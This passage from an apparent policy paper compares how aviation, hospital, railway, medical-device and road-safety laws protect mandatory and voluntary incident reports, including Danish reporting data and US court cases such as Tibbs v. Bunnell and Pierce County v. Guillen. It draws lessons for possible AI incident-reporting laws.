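The text does not settle whether two provisions also protect organisations. Neither the immunity for inadvertent breaches of the law nor Article 15's ban on using reports to attribute blame specifies whose mistakes it covers, so an airline could argue that both cover its own. It could cite EUROCONTROL, which in 2006 described the EU position under an earlier directive as protecting "individuals or organisations" except in cases of gross negligence. But the preamble justifies the immunity by individuals' fear of incriminating themselves, which weakens the airline's argument.

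Even on the generous reading, an airline that reports a problem must carry out any corrective action it identifies and monitor whether the action works. If the authority finds the response inadequate, it must ensure that the airline does more. The preamble also calls for penalties against organisations that fail to analyse their reports or act on safety deficiencies.

The regulation is therefore a strong example of the candor view for employees but a much weaker one for companies. Anyone proposing to copy it for AI developers would have to decide whether to extend to companies the protections that European law clearly grants only to individuals.

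### The international standard leaves the choice open

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets global aviation rules in annexes to an international convention. The annexes contain standards and recommended practices. Countries must tell ICAO if they depart from a standard, but need not do so for a recommended practice.

ICAO's Annex 19, on safety management, includes a standard that requires countries to protect information from voluntary reporting systems and a recommended practice that encourages them to extend that protection to mandatory systems. A country that protects only voluntary reports, as the United States largely does, can therefore comply with the standard. ICAO lists both the EU regulation and the FAA's disclosure rule among its examples of laws that support the annex.

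The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* gives the inducement view as a reason countries might protect voluntary reports more, and the candor view as a reason they might protect mandatory and voluntary reports equally, though it uses neither name.

The latest revision of Annex 19, which is due to apply from November 26, 2026, kept the distinction (ICAO, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19*, 2025). The amendment turned several other recommendations into standards, including one on establishing a national safety policy, but left protection for mandatory systems as a recommendation. The annex also still requires countries with public-records laws to make an exception for voluntarily supplied safety information, with no matching requirement for compelled information.

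Where a country extends protection to mandatory reports, Annex 19 is in some ways broader than the EU regulation. Its principles cover civil and criminal proceedings as well as disciplinary and administrative ones, and they expressly include organisations. However, a competent authority, which may be a court, can allow an exception for apparent gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime. It can also release information that is necessary for justice or safety if the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future reporting.

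For lawsuits against airlines, the ICAO manual suggests presuming that the claimant may not use protected information. The claimant can overcome this presumption by specifying the information and showing that it is relevant and unavailable from any other source. Compared with an absolute bar on use, this would help an injured passenger whose evidence exists only in the airline's files, but it would make the protection less predictable for the airline.

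The manual also gives an example of why an employer may need to act on a report even when the reporter has immunity. An air traffic controller briefly loses consciousness at work. No aircraft come too close together, and the controller's own report is the only proof of the event. The employer may have to take the controller off duty for medical tests, but the controller should not lose pay or reputation as a result. ICAO warns that if the employer simply dismissed the controller, others would be very unlikely to report similar events.

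### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Denmark adopted a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive system 13 years before the EU regulation. Before that, in 1997, freedom-of-information law had forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to a presentation by Christensen (2007), an official of the authority, in *Learning from Incidents*.

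Danish air traffic controllers had to report losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, even though Denmark had prosecuted controllers over such events. In 2000, the head of their association said on national television that controllers left these incidents unreported because they feared punishment and exposure. Sweden, with about the same amount of civilian air traffic, recorded considerably more safety incidents. Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, gives this account in a contribution to the EUROCONTROL guidance.

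The Danish parliament responded by unanimously passing a law in May 2001 that required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report, with a fine for those who did not. The law gave immunity from prosecution and discipline to people who reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage and substance abuse. It also exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests and made it an offence to breach their confidentiality. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, explains that the country considered all three features necessary: mandatory reporting, confidentiality and protection from punishment.

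Reporting began on August 15, 2001, and Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours. The longer-term changes were as follows:

| Type of report | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers to Naviair | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year | A much wider duty, with new protections |
| Losses of separation | About 15 a year | 40 to 50 a year, two years later | New protections for events that controllers already had to report |
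| Reports from pilots on flight operations | Earlier system without a duty | More than 75% higher | A new duty and new protections |

The 65-fold increase in the first row is poor evidence that the protections led to more reports, because controllers had to report many kinds of event for the first time. A duty without any immunity would also have produced more reports. Naviair warns against comparing the totals directly. The figure for pilots has the same problem.

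The separation figures are much better evidence because reporting these events was mandatory both before and after the reform. Reports still roughly tripled, and they concerned events for which controllers had faced punishment. This supports the claim that fear can stop people from making reports the law requires, and that protection can help to restore compliance.

The protections may not have caused the whole increase. Naviair's management also wrote to every controller and ran an extensive briefing campaign. GAIN, citing a 2003 account by Nørbjerg, who worked at Naviair, adds that the company set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists, gave feedback to people who reported, and let them file electronically. The televised dispute may also have made controllers more aware of the problem. Some of the increase could even reflect more losses of separation, since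 Naviair compares only the numbers reported and gives no independent count from radar.

The fall in reports after 1997 helps to separate these influences. Reports halved after confidentiality disappeared, before the new duty existed. But pilots were then reporting voluntarily, so the fall shows the effect of exposure on voluntary reports more than on mandatory ones. Together, the two episodes make it likely that protection mattered in Denmark, but they don't show how much of the rise was due to immunity and how much to confidentiality.

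The counts are also a more direct measure of how often controllers reported than of how candidly they did so. Naviair could seek fuller accounts because its system was confidential but not anonymous. Investigators knew who had filed each report, so they could interview the controllers involved and compare their accounts with radar and voice recordings. Many controllers had asked during the briefings whether they could trust the system, and some still felt blamed when they read an investigation's conclusions. Naviair expected the real test of the system to come if Denmark had a fatal air disaster.

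Denmark received 3,617 of the new reports in 2002, about 69% of them on flight operations and 24% on air traffic control. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. The authority used the reports to find that runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, were mainly a problem among leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout. It ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and recorded incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The early rise may partly reflect greater awareness, but the later fall came while people were still filing thousands of reports a year.

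### What is known about the rest of Europe

An EU directive of 2003 had already called for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. But a EUROCONTROL task force concluded in 2005 that many legislators did not understand the need for a just culture, and that national judicial systems therefore did not accept it. FlightGlobal later quoted a senior EUROCONTROL official, Erik Merckx, who blamed poor incident reporting on the lack of such protection in most European states. EUROCONTROL was campaigning for the protections, but both judgments show that the directive did not immediately remove the fear of prosecution.

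These figures and judgments all predate the 2014 regulation, so they can't show how often authorities or employers have punished people since it took effect. The regulation created two ways to find out. From 2019, every member state must report to the European Commission every five years on how it applies the protections, including the work of the body that handles employees' complaints. The Commission also had to evaluate the whole regulation by November 2020, and it has published a *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* on how the regulation has been implemented.

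That evaluation was meant to cover, in particular, the regulation's contribution to reducing accidents and deaths. The protections are hard to judge this way because fatal accidents are rare and, according to the preamble, their rate had stayed fairly constant for a decade. Changes in aircraft, training or traffic could also affect that rate. A more direct test would compare reports with events that radar or flight recorders captured independently, to check how many people reported and what they left out.

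## US hospitals: public reports of serious harm, confidential reports of the rest

Unlike European aviation law, the best-known proposal for American hospitals would have treated mandatory and voluntary reports very differently. It appears in *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. The report estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year.

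The report recommended two separate systems. Hospitals would have to tell state governments about deaths and serious injuries that resulted from medical treatment. States would investigate, act against hospitals where necessary and publish what they found. Patients who sued could obtain the reports. Reports of near misses and lesser injuries would go to voluntary systems, and Congress would shield those reports from discovery.

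### Why the committee treated serious harm differently

At first, some committee members wanted to protect all reports, because fear of lawsuits discouraged hospitals from disclosing errors and correcting them. Others thought that the public had a right to know and that liability was a legitimate way to hold people responsible. The committee compromised by dividing reports according to the severity of the harm.

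In cases of serious harm, the committee put accountability first. It thought the public was entitled to learn about unsafe conditions and to expect hospitals to correct them. It wrote that requests for confidentiality and protection from liability "seem inappropriate in this context". It also expected exposure to improve safety, since hospitals would invest in prevention to avoid penalties and bad publicity.

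There was also a practical reason to treat serious events differently. The Institute of Medicine described them as "easy to identify and hard to conceal", which means p in the earlier calculation is high and a duty to report can work without protection. The family of a patient who dies on the operating table will ask why, but if a nurse notices the wrong drug in a syringe and replaces it, nobody else may ever know. Confidentiality also does patients less harm in the nurse's case, because nobody has an injury to sue over.

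The committee did want one limited protection for mandatory reports. The state would release information only after an investigation, because some adverse events involve no error and an early release could be inaccurate.

The practical argument is stronger for the event than for its explanation, because a hospital that reports an event can still leave out the explanation. State officials told the committee that the reports they received were inadequate and varied widely. The committee proposed a standard format, which someone who holds the inducement view would also choose. But it also cited experts who regard all reporting as fundamentally voluntary because organisations can avoid even legally required reports, which is close to the premise of the candor view.

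### Why voluntary reports needed a new law

An error report can help a claimant even if no judge would admit it at trial. In discovery, a claimant can demand any document that might reasonably lead to usable evidence, and a report may reveal which witnesses to question or which theory to pursue. Reports about other patients can also help. The Institute of Medicine describes a Florida case in which an obese patient claimed that her obstetrician had injured her child by delivering it on a standard bed instead of a drop-down one. The court let her see records of the doctor's other obese patients, with the names removed, because similar injuries would have warned the doctor about the method. De-identifying a report therefore reduces its legal risk but does not eliminate it.

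Existing privileges protected reports mainly while they stayed inside the hospital. Nearly every state's law protected peer review, in which clinicians judge their colleagues' work, but none expressly covered reports exchanged across state lines. A report to the hospital's lawyer lost its privilege once the hospital sent it to an outside database.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, faced this problem in 1996, when it introduced a system for reporting the most serious events. Hospitals feared that their internal analyses would lose their protection under state law if sent to the commission. The commission changed its policy so that its investigators could read the analyses at the hospital instead.

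The committee also mentioned making hospitals liable instead of individual clinicians, or compensating injured patients without asking who was at fault. Staff would then have less reason to hide errors, and reports might not need such elaborate protection. The committee did not analyse these ideas further, and Congress chose the narrower option of protecting the reports.

### The protected tier that Congress built

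The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created only the voluntary part of the committee's design and left mandatory reporting to the states. By November 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia had systems for reporting adverse events, according to *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

A hospital that takes part in the federal scheme works with a patient safety organization, a body that HHS lists for this purpose. The organization's main activity must be improving the safety and quality of care, and it can't be a health insurer. The hospital collects information in what the Act calls a patient safety evaluation system, which is often a database. The organization combines reports from many hospitals, analyses them and tells the hospitals what it has learned.

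Material that could improve care becomes "patient safety work product" if the hospital prepares it for the organization and reports it there. So do records of the hospital's own deliberations within the evaluation system. The U.S. Code protects this material in several ways:

- Claimants and regulators can't obtain it through a subpoena or discovery.
- Courts, agencies and professional disciplinary bodies can't admit it as evidence.
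- Federal and state public-records laws do not apply to it.
- Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses a version that identifies a provider, in breach of the Act, faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each disclosure.
- Hospitals can't dismiss staff, or deny them promotion, for reporting in good faith.

There are exceptions. In a criminal case, for example, a judge who has read the material privately can allow its use if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

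This goes further than a use bar, because claimants can't read the report. It also clearly covers the hospital as an organisation, whereas NASA's scheme and most of the European protections cover individuals. But it does not give immunity from enforcement or stop patients from suing on other evidence.

The Act does not protect medical records, billing information or other original records. It also does not protect information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system, even if the hospital sends a copy to the patient safety organization. Under the HHS rule published in the Federal Register as *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), hospitals must therefore meet outside reporting duties with unprotected information. HHS later explained, almost exactly in line with the inducement view, that the Act was meant for "additional information created through voluntary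 patient safety activities", and not for records that hospitals already had to make.

Protection therefore depends on why someone wrote a document, not on how severe the event was. A nurse's written account of a patient's injury can be protected if she wrote it for the patient safety organization, but it is unprotected if the hospital wanted it to prepare for a possible claim. She can testify about what she saw in either case. A single event can produce both protected and unprotected documents, and hospitals and patients soon disagreed about which were which.

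### When one report serves both tiers

Luvetta Goff died in January 2011 from complications of spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A surgical nurse entered a report into the hospital's patient safety database the same day. Staff wrote all incident reports in the database, which automatically sent them to the patient safety organization every 45 days. But Kentucky also required hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, and the hospital had no separate set. When Goff's estate sued her surgeons and asked for the nurse's report, the surgeons claimed the federal privilege.

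The lead opinion in the Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) rejected that claim. Under that opinion, a hospital can't make information privileged by storing it only in a protected database if the information normally belongs in a report the state requires. A trial judge should read the document privately and separate that information from anything the Act protects.

Two justices dissented. They agreed that Goff's estate was entitled to the required information but thought it should come from the hospital's state-mandated records. They argued that hospitals would be less willing to join the federal scheme if judges could search the protected files. They proposed that the estate demand that the hospital produce the missing report.

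HHS responded to such disputes in its May 2016 guidance, which described two apparent abuses. Some providers seemed to keep required records only in the protected system and then refuse to disclose them. Others seemed to write the required record elsewhere, put a copy in the protected system, destroy the original and claim privilege for the copy. Under the guidance, a legally required record is unprotected wherever the provider keeps it. A copy in the protected system also loses its protection if the provider no longer has the original but must still keep the record. HHS acknowledged that this rule on copies differed from its earlier position.

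The guidance suggests keeping two separate systems. A hospital that is unsure whether it will need information for a state report can hold it in the protected system. The hospital can remove the information and give up the privilege at any point before it reports the information to the patient safety organization.

Four months later, in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), the Supreme Court of Kentucky used the guidance to reach a position between the opinions in *Tibbs*, neither of which had won a majority. If a hospital proves that it has met its state reporting duties, a judge has no reason to look inside the protected system. If it can't prove this, the judge may read the protected files and release whatever the required reports usually contain. The rule gives hospitals a good reason to complete the mandatory reports.

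Florida's constitution goes further, giving patients access to records of "any adverse medical incident", including acts that could have injured a patient but did not. In a malpractice case, Southern Baptist Hospital withheld documents, mainly occurrence reports, because it had sent them to its patient safety organization, according to the law firm Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*. The state's highest court ruled for the patient, holding that a hospital can't shield documents by choosing to place them in the federal system, according to Justia's summary of *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017).

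Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether state law may override Congress's definition of patient safety work product. The Court declined to hear the case in October 2017, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

The Kentucky decisions removed protection only from information the state requires. The Florida reasoning could remove it from nearly everything, because a patient's right to see records of near misses covers much of what a hospital would tell a patient safety organization. The medical profession objected, and Parks warned in *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an article for the American Medical Association, that exposing such reports in malpractice cases can discourage information sharing.

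### Where the dispute stands

Baker Donelson, a law firm, read the Florida decision as protecting a report only if the hospital created it solely for a patient safety organization. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, rejected that kind of test in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* (2024). Tara Loux, a doctor BayCare had dismissed after surgical errors, sued for discrimination and sought its files on doctors who had made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files, partly because BayCare also used them for internal reviews.

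The appeals court found nothing in the Act that limits the privilege to documents with one purpose. BayCare had also followed HHS's recommendation by filing its mandatory reports through the state's portal and keeping its copies outside the protected database. After reconsidering the case, the trial judge held in July 2024 that the files were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024). Florida's own courts have also upheld the privilege in some cases, including a 2023 case in which a state appeals court applied it to a hospital's report on a visitor's fall, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023).

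Kentucky's highest court returned to the subject in December 2025. Marietta Jones, a patient at a hospital in Paducah, had fallen on the way to the bathroom with one caregiver beside her. Staff found the next day that her hip was broken. Her illness had left her confused, and she does not remember the fall. Her medical record contained no account of where or how it happened. The hospital refused to release its eight-page incident report or its 40-page root cause analysis, a study of why an error occurred and how to prevent another.

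The Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025) gave Jones the first document but not the second:

| Source of information | Can Jones obtain it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record | Yes | The Act excludes medical records |
| Incident report | Yes | The hospital wrote it to meet a state duty to track incidents |
| Root cause analysis | No, not even the facts in it | The hospital prepared it for its patient safety organization and sent it there |
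| The caregiver | Yes, by questioning the caregiver under oath | The privilege does not stop her from investigating the facts in other ways |

The Institute of Medicine had predicted that serious harm would be hard to conceal, and the broken hip was. The hospital could more easily have concealed the circumstances of the fall, because Jones had to learn them from its documents and its employee. The ruling also gives staff a reason to write a brief incident report and save any criticism for the later analysis, which no claimant can read. Nothing in the court's opinion suggests that whoever wrote the report on this fall did so.

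It can also be hard to predict when a duty removes protection. Kentucky's regulation requires hospitals to have effective procedures for tracking incidents. It mentions transfusion reactions, drug reactions and medication errors, but not falls. The hospital's own policy required staff to report a fall before the end of the shift, yet the court treated the report as one the state required. But in the BayCare case, a Florida law that required hospitals to have peer review procedures did not make the resulting files mandatory records. An AI law with a general duty to "track incidents" could create the same uncertainty about whether a developer's internal reviews are protected.

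### States that make reports both mandatory and confidential

Pennsylvania's laws require hospitals, surgical facilities, birthing centres, nursing homes and others to report both "serious events" and "incidents" to a state system, and the information they submit is confidential, according to HHS. That confidentiality covers reports of serious injuries that the Institute of Medicine would have left open to claimants and the public.

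Maine requires hospitals to send the state a root cause analysis of each of the most serious events, as well as a description of what happened. Reports of near misses are voluntary. State law makes the reported information confidential and privileged. Without that protection, the requirement would expose the kind of analysis that Kentucky's court kept from Jones, because the federal Act does not cover a document that a hospital prepares for a regulator. This is a strong practical argument for the candor view. A legislature that wants to require a company to explain its own failure, and not just report it, may have to protect the explanation or accept a guarded one.

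Under New York's compromise, a statute protects hospitals' individual reports from public disclosure, and the courts have upheld it, according to officials the Institute of Medicine interviewed. But if the health department investigates an event and takes official action, the patient and the public can see its findings.

Around the time of the committee's work, New York received about 20,000 reports a year. Colorado's mandatory system received 17 in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. These figures don't show that confidentiality led to more reports in New York, because New York has several times as many people, its system dated from 1985, and states define reportable events differently. Totals also depend on who must report. Connecticut received almost 15,000 reports in 1996, of which 14,000 came from nursing homes. Colorado's increase suggests that a legal duty alone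 may produce very little at first. The committee thought that training, clear definitions and feedback also affected how much people reported.

### Stated fears and observed behaviour

Hospitals and doctors have consistently said that fear of lawsuits suppresses reporting. The director of a voluntary programme for medication errors told the Institute of Medicine that the risk of a subpoena probably contributed to substantial underreporting, although the programme had never received one. Hospitals and doctors may sincerely fear lawsuits more than the risk justifies. If so, a law that removes this small risk could increase reporting, but so might better information about how small it is.

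Reports on drug reactions suggest that fear of legal consequences only partly explains underreporting, and that effort and habit also matter. Doctors can report reactions voluntarily to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has no power to penalise them, yet the Institute of Medicine found that people still thought reactions were underreported. Of about 235,000 reports a year, 90% came from manufacturers, which had to report, although some of these reactions were first reported to the manufacturer by a doctor. In one experiment, paying people to report increased the number of reports, but the increase did not last after the payments stopped.

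Hospitals' response to the 2005 Act is better evidence that they take discovery seriously. If HHS was right, some providers rearranged their records or destroyed originals to keep documents from claimants. That does not show that they would have written fewer reports without the privilege. Kentucky's courts had allowed claimants to obtain incident reports before *Tibbs*, and the reports in the Goff and Jones cases date from the day of the event. The risk of disclosure did not stop staff from filing reports, though it may have affected what they wrote.

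The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, is a clearer example of people avoiding a mandatory report. Insurers must report to it when they pay a malpractice claim for a named practitioner. The public can't see the entries, but hospitals can consult them when deciding whether to let a doctor practise there. The Institute of Medicine reported claims that some physicians avoided an entry by arranging for a corporate defendant to settle in its own name and for the claimant to drop them from the lawsuit. Officials who ran the database believed that reporting was good, so the practice may have been uncommon. It would still be a rational response to the rules, because keeping a report from the public does little for a doctor who mainly worries about what the next hospital will see.

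## Railways, medical devices and road safety data: compelled reports kept out of court

Under American hospital law, claimants can usually obtain the records a state requires, while the records hospitals add voluntarily are protected. Federal railway law has instead protected required reports for more than a century. Railroads must report their accidents every month, and people who sue over those accidents can't use the reports. Congress later passed similar rules for hospitals' reports on medical devices and for data that states collect on dangerous roads.

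### Railways: a sworn report that no claimant can use

The railway rule began with the U.S. Congress's *An Act Requiring common carriers engaged in interstate commerce* (1901). It required an officer of each railroad to send the Interstate Commerce Commission a monthly report, under oath, on collisions, derailments and accidents to passengers or working employees, including their causes. A railroad that filed late faced a fine of up to $100 a day, but nobody could use the report against it in a suit for damages.

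U.S. Congress (1910) replaced that law nine years later with the Accident Reports Act. The Act extended the reporting duty to any accident that injured people or damaged equipment or track, and gave the Commission power to investigate serious ones. It also widened the use bar to cover the Commission's own reports as well as the railroads'. The bar no longer applied only to use "against" the railroad, so a railroad could not rely on its report in its own defence either.

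The current version, the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, bars any part of a railroad's accident report, or of the government's investigation report, from being "used in a civil action for damages" resulting from a matter the report mentions. Under the U.S. Code's *Accidents and Incidents*, railroads must still report monthly, under oath, and give the cause of each accident. If a railroad blames human error, the employees it blames may add their own statements. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which now receives the reports, treats those statements as part of the railroad's report, so the bar covers them too.

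Neither of the early Acts gives a reason for the bar. The most likely reason is that railroads had to state causes under oath. Without the bar, their monthly reports would have given claimants a sworn account of what went wrong in time to use it in a lawsuit.

The bar applies only to suits for damages, so the government can still use a report to impose a penalty. The bar also does not make the reports secret. The 1910 Act required the Commission to publish its investigation reports, and the FRA publishes yearly statistics drawn from what railroads file. Journalists and regulators therefore lose very little, while injured people who sue are at a disadvantage because they cannot use the reports in court.

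How much keeping these reports out of court harms an injured person's case depends on what other evidence they can get. In *Castellano v. Pennsylvania-Reading Seashore Lines*, Kirkpatrick held that claimants could not obtain the filed reports even in discovery, because the statute at the time barred their use "for any purpose". But courts have refused to extend the bar to the railroad's other documents. In an earlier ruling quoted in *Yanick v. Pennsylvania Railroad*, the court allowed a claimant to have the transcript of the railroad's own investigation, since the statute mentioned only the report.

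Jose Villa, an assistant foreman at the railroad BNSF, was injured in 1999 when a hydraulic spike remover kicked back and hit him in the stomach. BNSF recorded the accident on an internal form, which its staff normally used to prepare the report to the FRA. It argued that the form deserved the same protection as the report because it contained the same information. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Jose Villa, Appellee, v. Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company, Appellant* (Wollman, 2005). The statute protects only reports that a railroad files, and regulations required BNSF to keep the form and show it to the injured employee on request, but not to file it. The court upheld an award of $703,268.

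So a railroad worker can often use the internal form to prove facts that he can't prove with the official report. The earlier calculation's q, the chance that liability still follows a protected report, therefore remains high. The bar keeps filing from adding much to the railroad's legal risk, but it doesn't make the railroad more willing to write things down.

Claimants may also be able to use reports of other accidents, because the bar applies only to damages from "a matter mentioned in the report". On a literal reading, a report on last year's collision at a crossing can be used in a suit over this year's. In *Zimmerman v. Norfolk Southern Corporation* (2013), a motorcyclist was partially paralysed when he hit a locomotive at a crossing where a building hid the tracks. The Third Circuit revived his claim that the railroad had failed to warn him, and held that the trial judge had been wrong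 to exclude accident reports and reports on the crossing, according to FindLaw's summary.

### Medical devices: protection for the hospital but not the manufacturer

The U.S. Code's *Records and reports on devices* requires a hospital to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days when a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death. For a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it does not know who made the device. The manufacturer must then make its own report to the FDA. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

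The hospital's report has two protections. The FDA may not reveal which hospital filed it, except to the manufacturer, to certain other parts of the government, or when enforcing the reporting rules. In a civil action between private parties, the report may not be admitted into evidence "or otherwise" used. The same bar covers reports by hospital employees and by doctors who had no duty to report. This clause treats compelled and volunteered reports identically, which is rare in American law.

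Manufacturers' reports have no such bar. The closest protection is the U.S. Code's *Safety report disclaimers*, which says that a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused harm and that the company may deny that it did. A claimant can still put the report before a jury if the judge allows it. MDDI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* notes that several courts have allowed this, and that anyone can search adverse event reports in a free FDA database. The same death can therefore produce two reports, only one of which the patient's family may be able to use in court.

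The statute does not explain this difference. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting* describes hospitals and manufacturers as sharing the worry that jurors will treat early reports, which are often incomplete or wrong, as established science, so hospitals' fear of lawsuits does not account for the difference.

The FDA's 1984 regulations required manufacturers to report. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, and the FDA has described the purpose as more complete reporting. Hospitals would be reporting on other companies' products and stood to gain little by doing so. According to The Gray Sheet's *Device User Facility Civil Penalties Will Go Into Effect*, they would face civil penalties only after the FDA had told Congress that they were not complying adequately. A duty with no immediate fine is close to a request, so even someone who holds the inducement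 view could accept that reports made under it needed protection.

Once a hospital has told the FDA about a death, a manufacturer that says nothing is likely to be caught, so manufacturers need less encouragement to report deaths. This reasoning works poorly for malfunctions without injuries, because the statute itself does not require hospitals to report them and the manufacturer may be the only one who knows about them. A law on AI incidents could distinguish in a similar way between the businesses that use a model and the company that developed it, but it would have the same gap for near misses.

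The hospital loses its protection if whoever made the report knew that the information in it was false. Honest mistakes stay protected, which makes sense for a report due within days of the event. But the exception refers to false information "contained in the report", so it may not cover deliberate omissions. If a hospital left out the most important fact, as Cruise did, but everything it wrote was true, the report could still be protected on a literal reading. A legislature that wants candor in return for protection would do better to mention omissions explicitly.

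### Road safety data and *Pierce County v. Guillen*

The best judicial statement of the candor view comes from a dispute about a road junction. Under the Hazard Elimination Program, the federal government paid state and local authorities to improve their most dangerous roads. To qualify, they had to survey all their public roads, identify the hazardous places and rank them for repair. The survey was not strictly mandatory, because authorities faced no fine for declining, but they could not get the money without it.

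States soon complained that claimants could use the survey's list of known hazards to show that an authority knew about a dangerous junction before a crash, even though no state could fix every junction at once. The Secretary of Transportation passed this complaint on to Congress in 1976. By 1983 the department itself was worried that states were reluctant to be forthcoming and thorough, and it recommended legislation.

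Congress responded in 1987 with section 409 of the highway title, which kept reports and data compiled for the program out of evidence. Some state courts decided that claimants could still obtain the documents before trial, so in 1991 Congress protected them from discovery as well. Other courts protected only what an authority had created for the program, not the police reports and other raw data it had gathered, so in 1995 Congress added the words "or collected" to cover that material.

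The protection is broader than the railway bar in one respect, because it applies to any suit over an accident "at a location mentioned or addressed" in the data. A survey from one year can therefore be kept out of a case about a crash several years later. The railway statute's wording does not clearly cover later accidents. For AI, the equivalent choice would be whether to protect a report only in suits over the incident it describes or in every suit over the same model. The second would be a much larger concession.

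Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a crash at a junction in Pierce County, Washington, on July 5, 1996. The county had asked for federal money to improve the junction and been refused. It asked again that April and received approval three weeks after her death. Her husband, Ignacio Guillen, asked for the junction's accident history, but the county refused, citing section 409. The state's highest court then held that the 1995 amendment was unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003, via FindLaw).

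The Court first had to decide what section 409 covered, and considered three readings:

| Document | County's reading | Guillen family's reading | The Court's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident report held by the sheriff, who wrote it for law enforcement | Protected | Available | Available |
| Copy of that report, which the public works department collected for its funding application | Protected | Available | Protected |
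| Memorandum that the public works department wrote for the application | Protected | Protected | Protected |

The Court rejected the family's reading because it would have made the 1995 amendment pointless. It rejected the county's because courts should read evidentiary privileges narrowly, as they "impede the search for the truth". It adopted the federal government's middle reading, under which a claimant has to ask the sheriff and can't collect the county's assembled file. The county had also accepted that witnesses could testify from what they knew independently of the protected documents.

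The Court held that the Constitution allowed Congress to pass section 409 under its power over interstate commerce. Authorities had been reluctant to comply fully because the survey gave claimants much of their evidence in one place. Congress could "reasonably believe" that removing this side effect would lead to more diligent data collection, more candid discussion of hazardous places, better decisions and safer roads. This reasoning covers both parts of the candor problem, because an authority that fears its own data can search less thoroughly for hazards as well as say less about those it finds. The Court did not find that road surveys had improved, because it only had to decide whether Congress's belief was reasonable.

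*Guillen* also suggests an answer to the inducement view's argument that secrecy deprives the public of nothing only if the government would otherwise lack the information. The Court applied much the same test to data gathered under a federal requirement, and found no sign that Congress wanted to leave claimants "worse off than they would have been" if the funding program had never existed. Without the program there would have been no survey, but the sheriff would still have had his accident reports, which remain available to claimants. A use bar limited to documents created or gathered because of a reporting duty passes this test.

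Someone who holds the inducement view can object to the baseline. Congress had a third option, to require the survey and let claimants use it, and compared with that, claimants clearly lost something. The answer depends on whether the survey would have been as good without the protection, which is again a question of evidence.

### Does the Constitution require protection?

The Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be compelled to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. This right does not extend to companies, and it covers individuals' incident reports less often than one might expect. Where it does apply, the government might have to protect compelled reports whatever it thinks of the policy arguments.

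The leading case on individuals is *California v. Byers* (1971). California required drivers involved in an accident that damaged property to stop and give their name and address. Byers, charged with failing to do so, argued that stopping would have helped to convict him of a traffic offence. To preserve the law, the state's highest court had added a use bar, which stopped prosecutors from using what the driver disclosed. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the law was valid without one. Four of the majority reasoned that the duty applied to all drivers, not a group suspected of crime, and that giving one's name was a neutral act. The fifth, Justice Harlan, thought the risk of incrimination was real but that the state's need for the information outweighed it.

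*Byers* does not settle whether a law could compel a driver to explain the crash. An engineer who must state in an incident report what she did, and why, discloses much more than a name and address. If she faces a realistic risk of prosecution, she may be able to refuse, and the government would have to do without her account or promise not to use it against her. The privilege would not protect her from a lawsuit for damages or from losing her job, because it concerns only criminal liability.

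Companies have had no such privilege since the early twentieth century. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the records of two companies from Randy Braswell, their president and sole shareholder. He argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that he still had to produce them, because he held them on the companies' behalf. It added one small protection by barring prosecutors from telling a jury that Braswell himself had produced the records.

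*Braswell* concerned existing records, while an incident report has to be written. But a company can't avoid answering by choosing an author who would incriminate himself. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court said that a corporation facing written questions in a civil case must appoint someone who can answer without that risk. Legislators can therefore compel a company to report its own failures without offering legal protection in return. Congress chose to create the railway, device and road bars, which block damages suits rather than prosecutions and so protect against something the Fifth Amendment never covered. The same is true of CIRCIA's use bar for compelled cyber reports.

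### Did the bars produce better reports?

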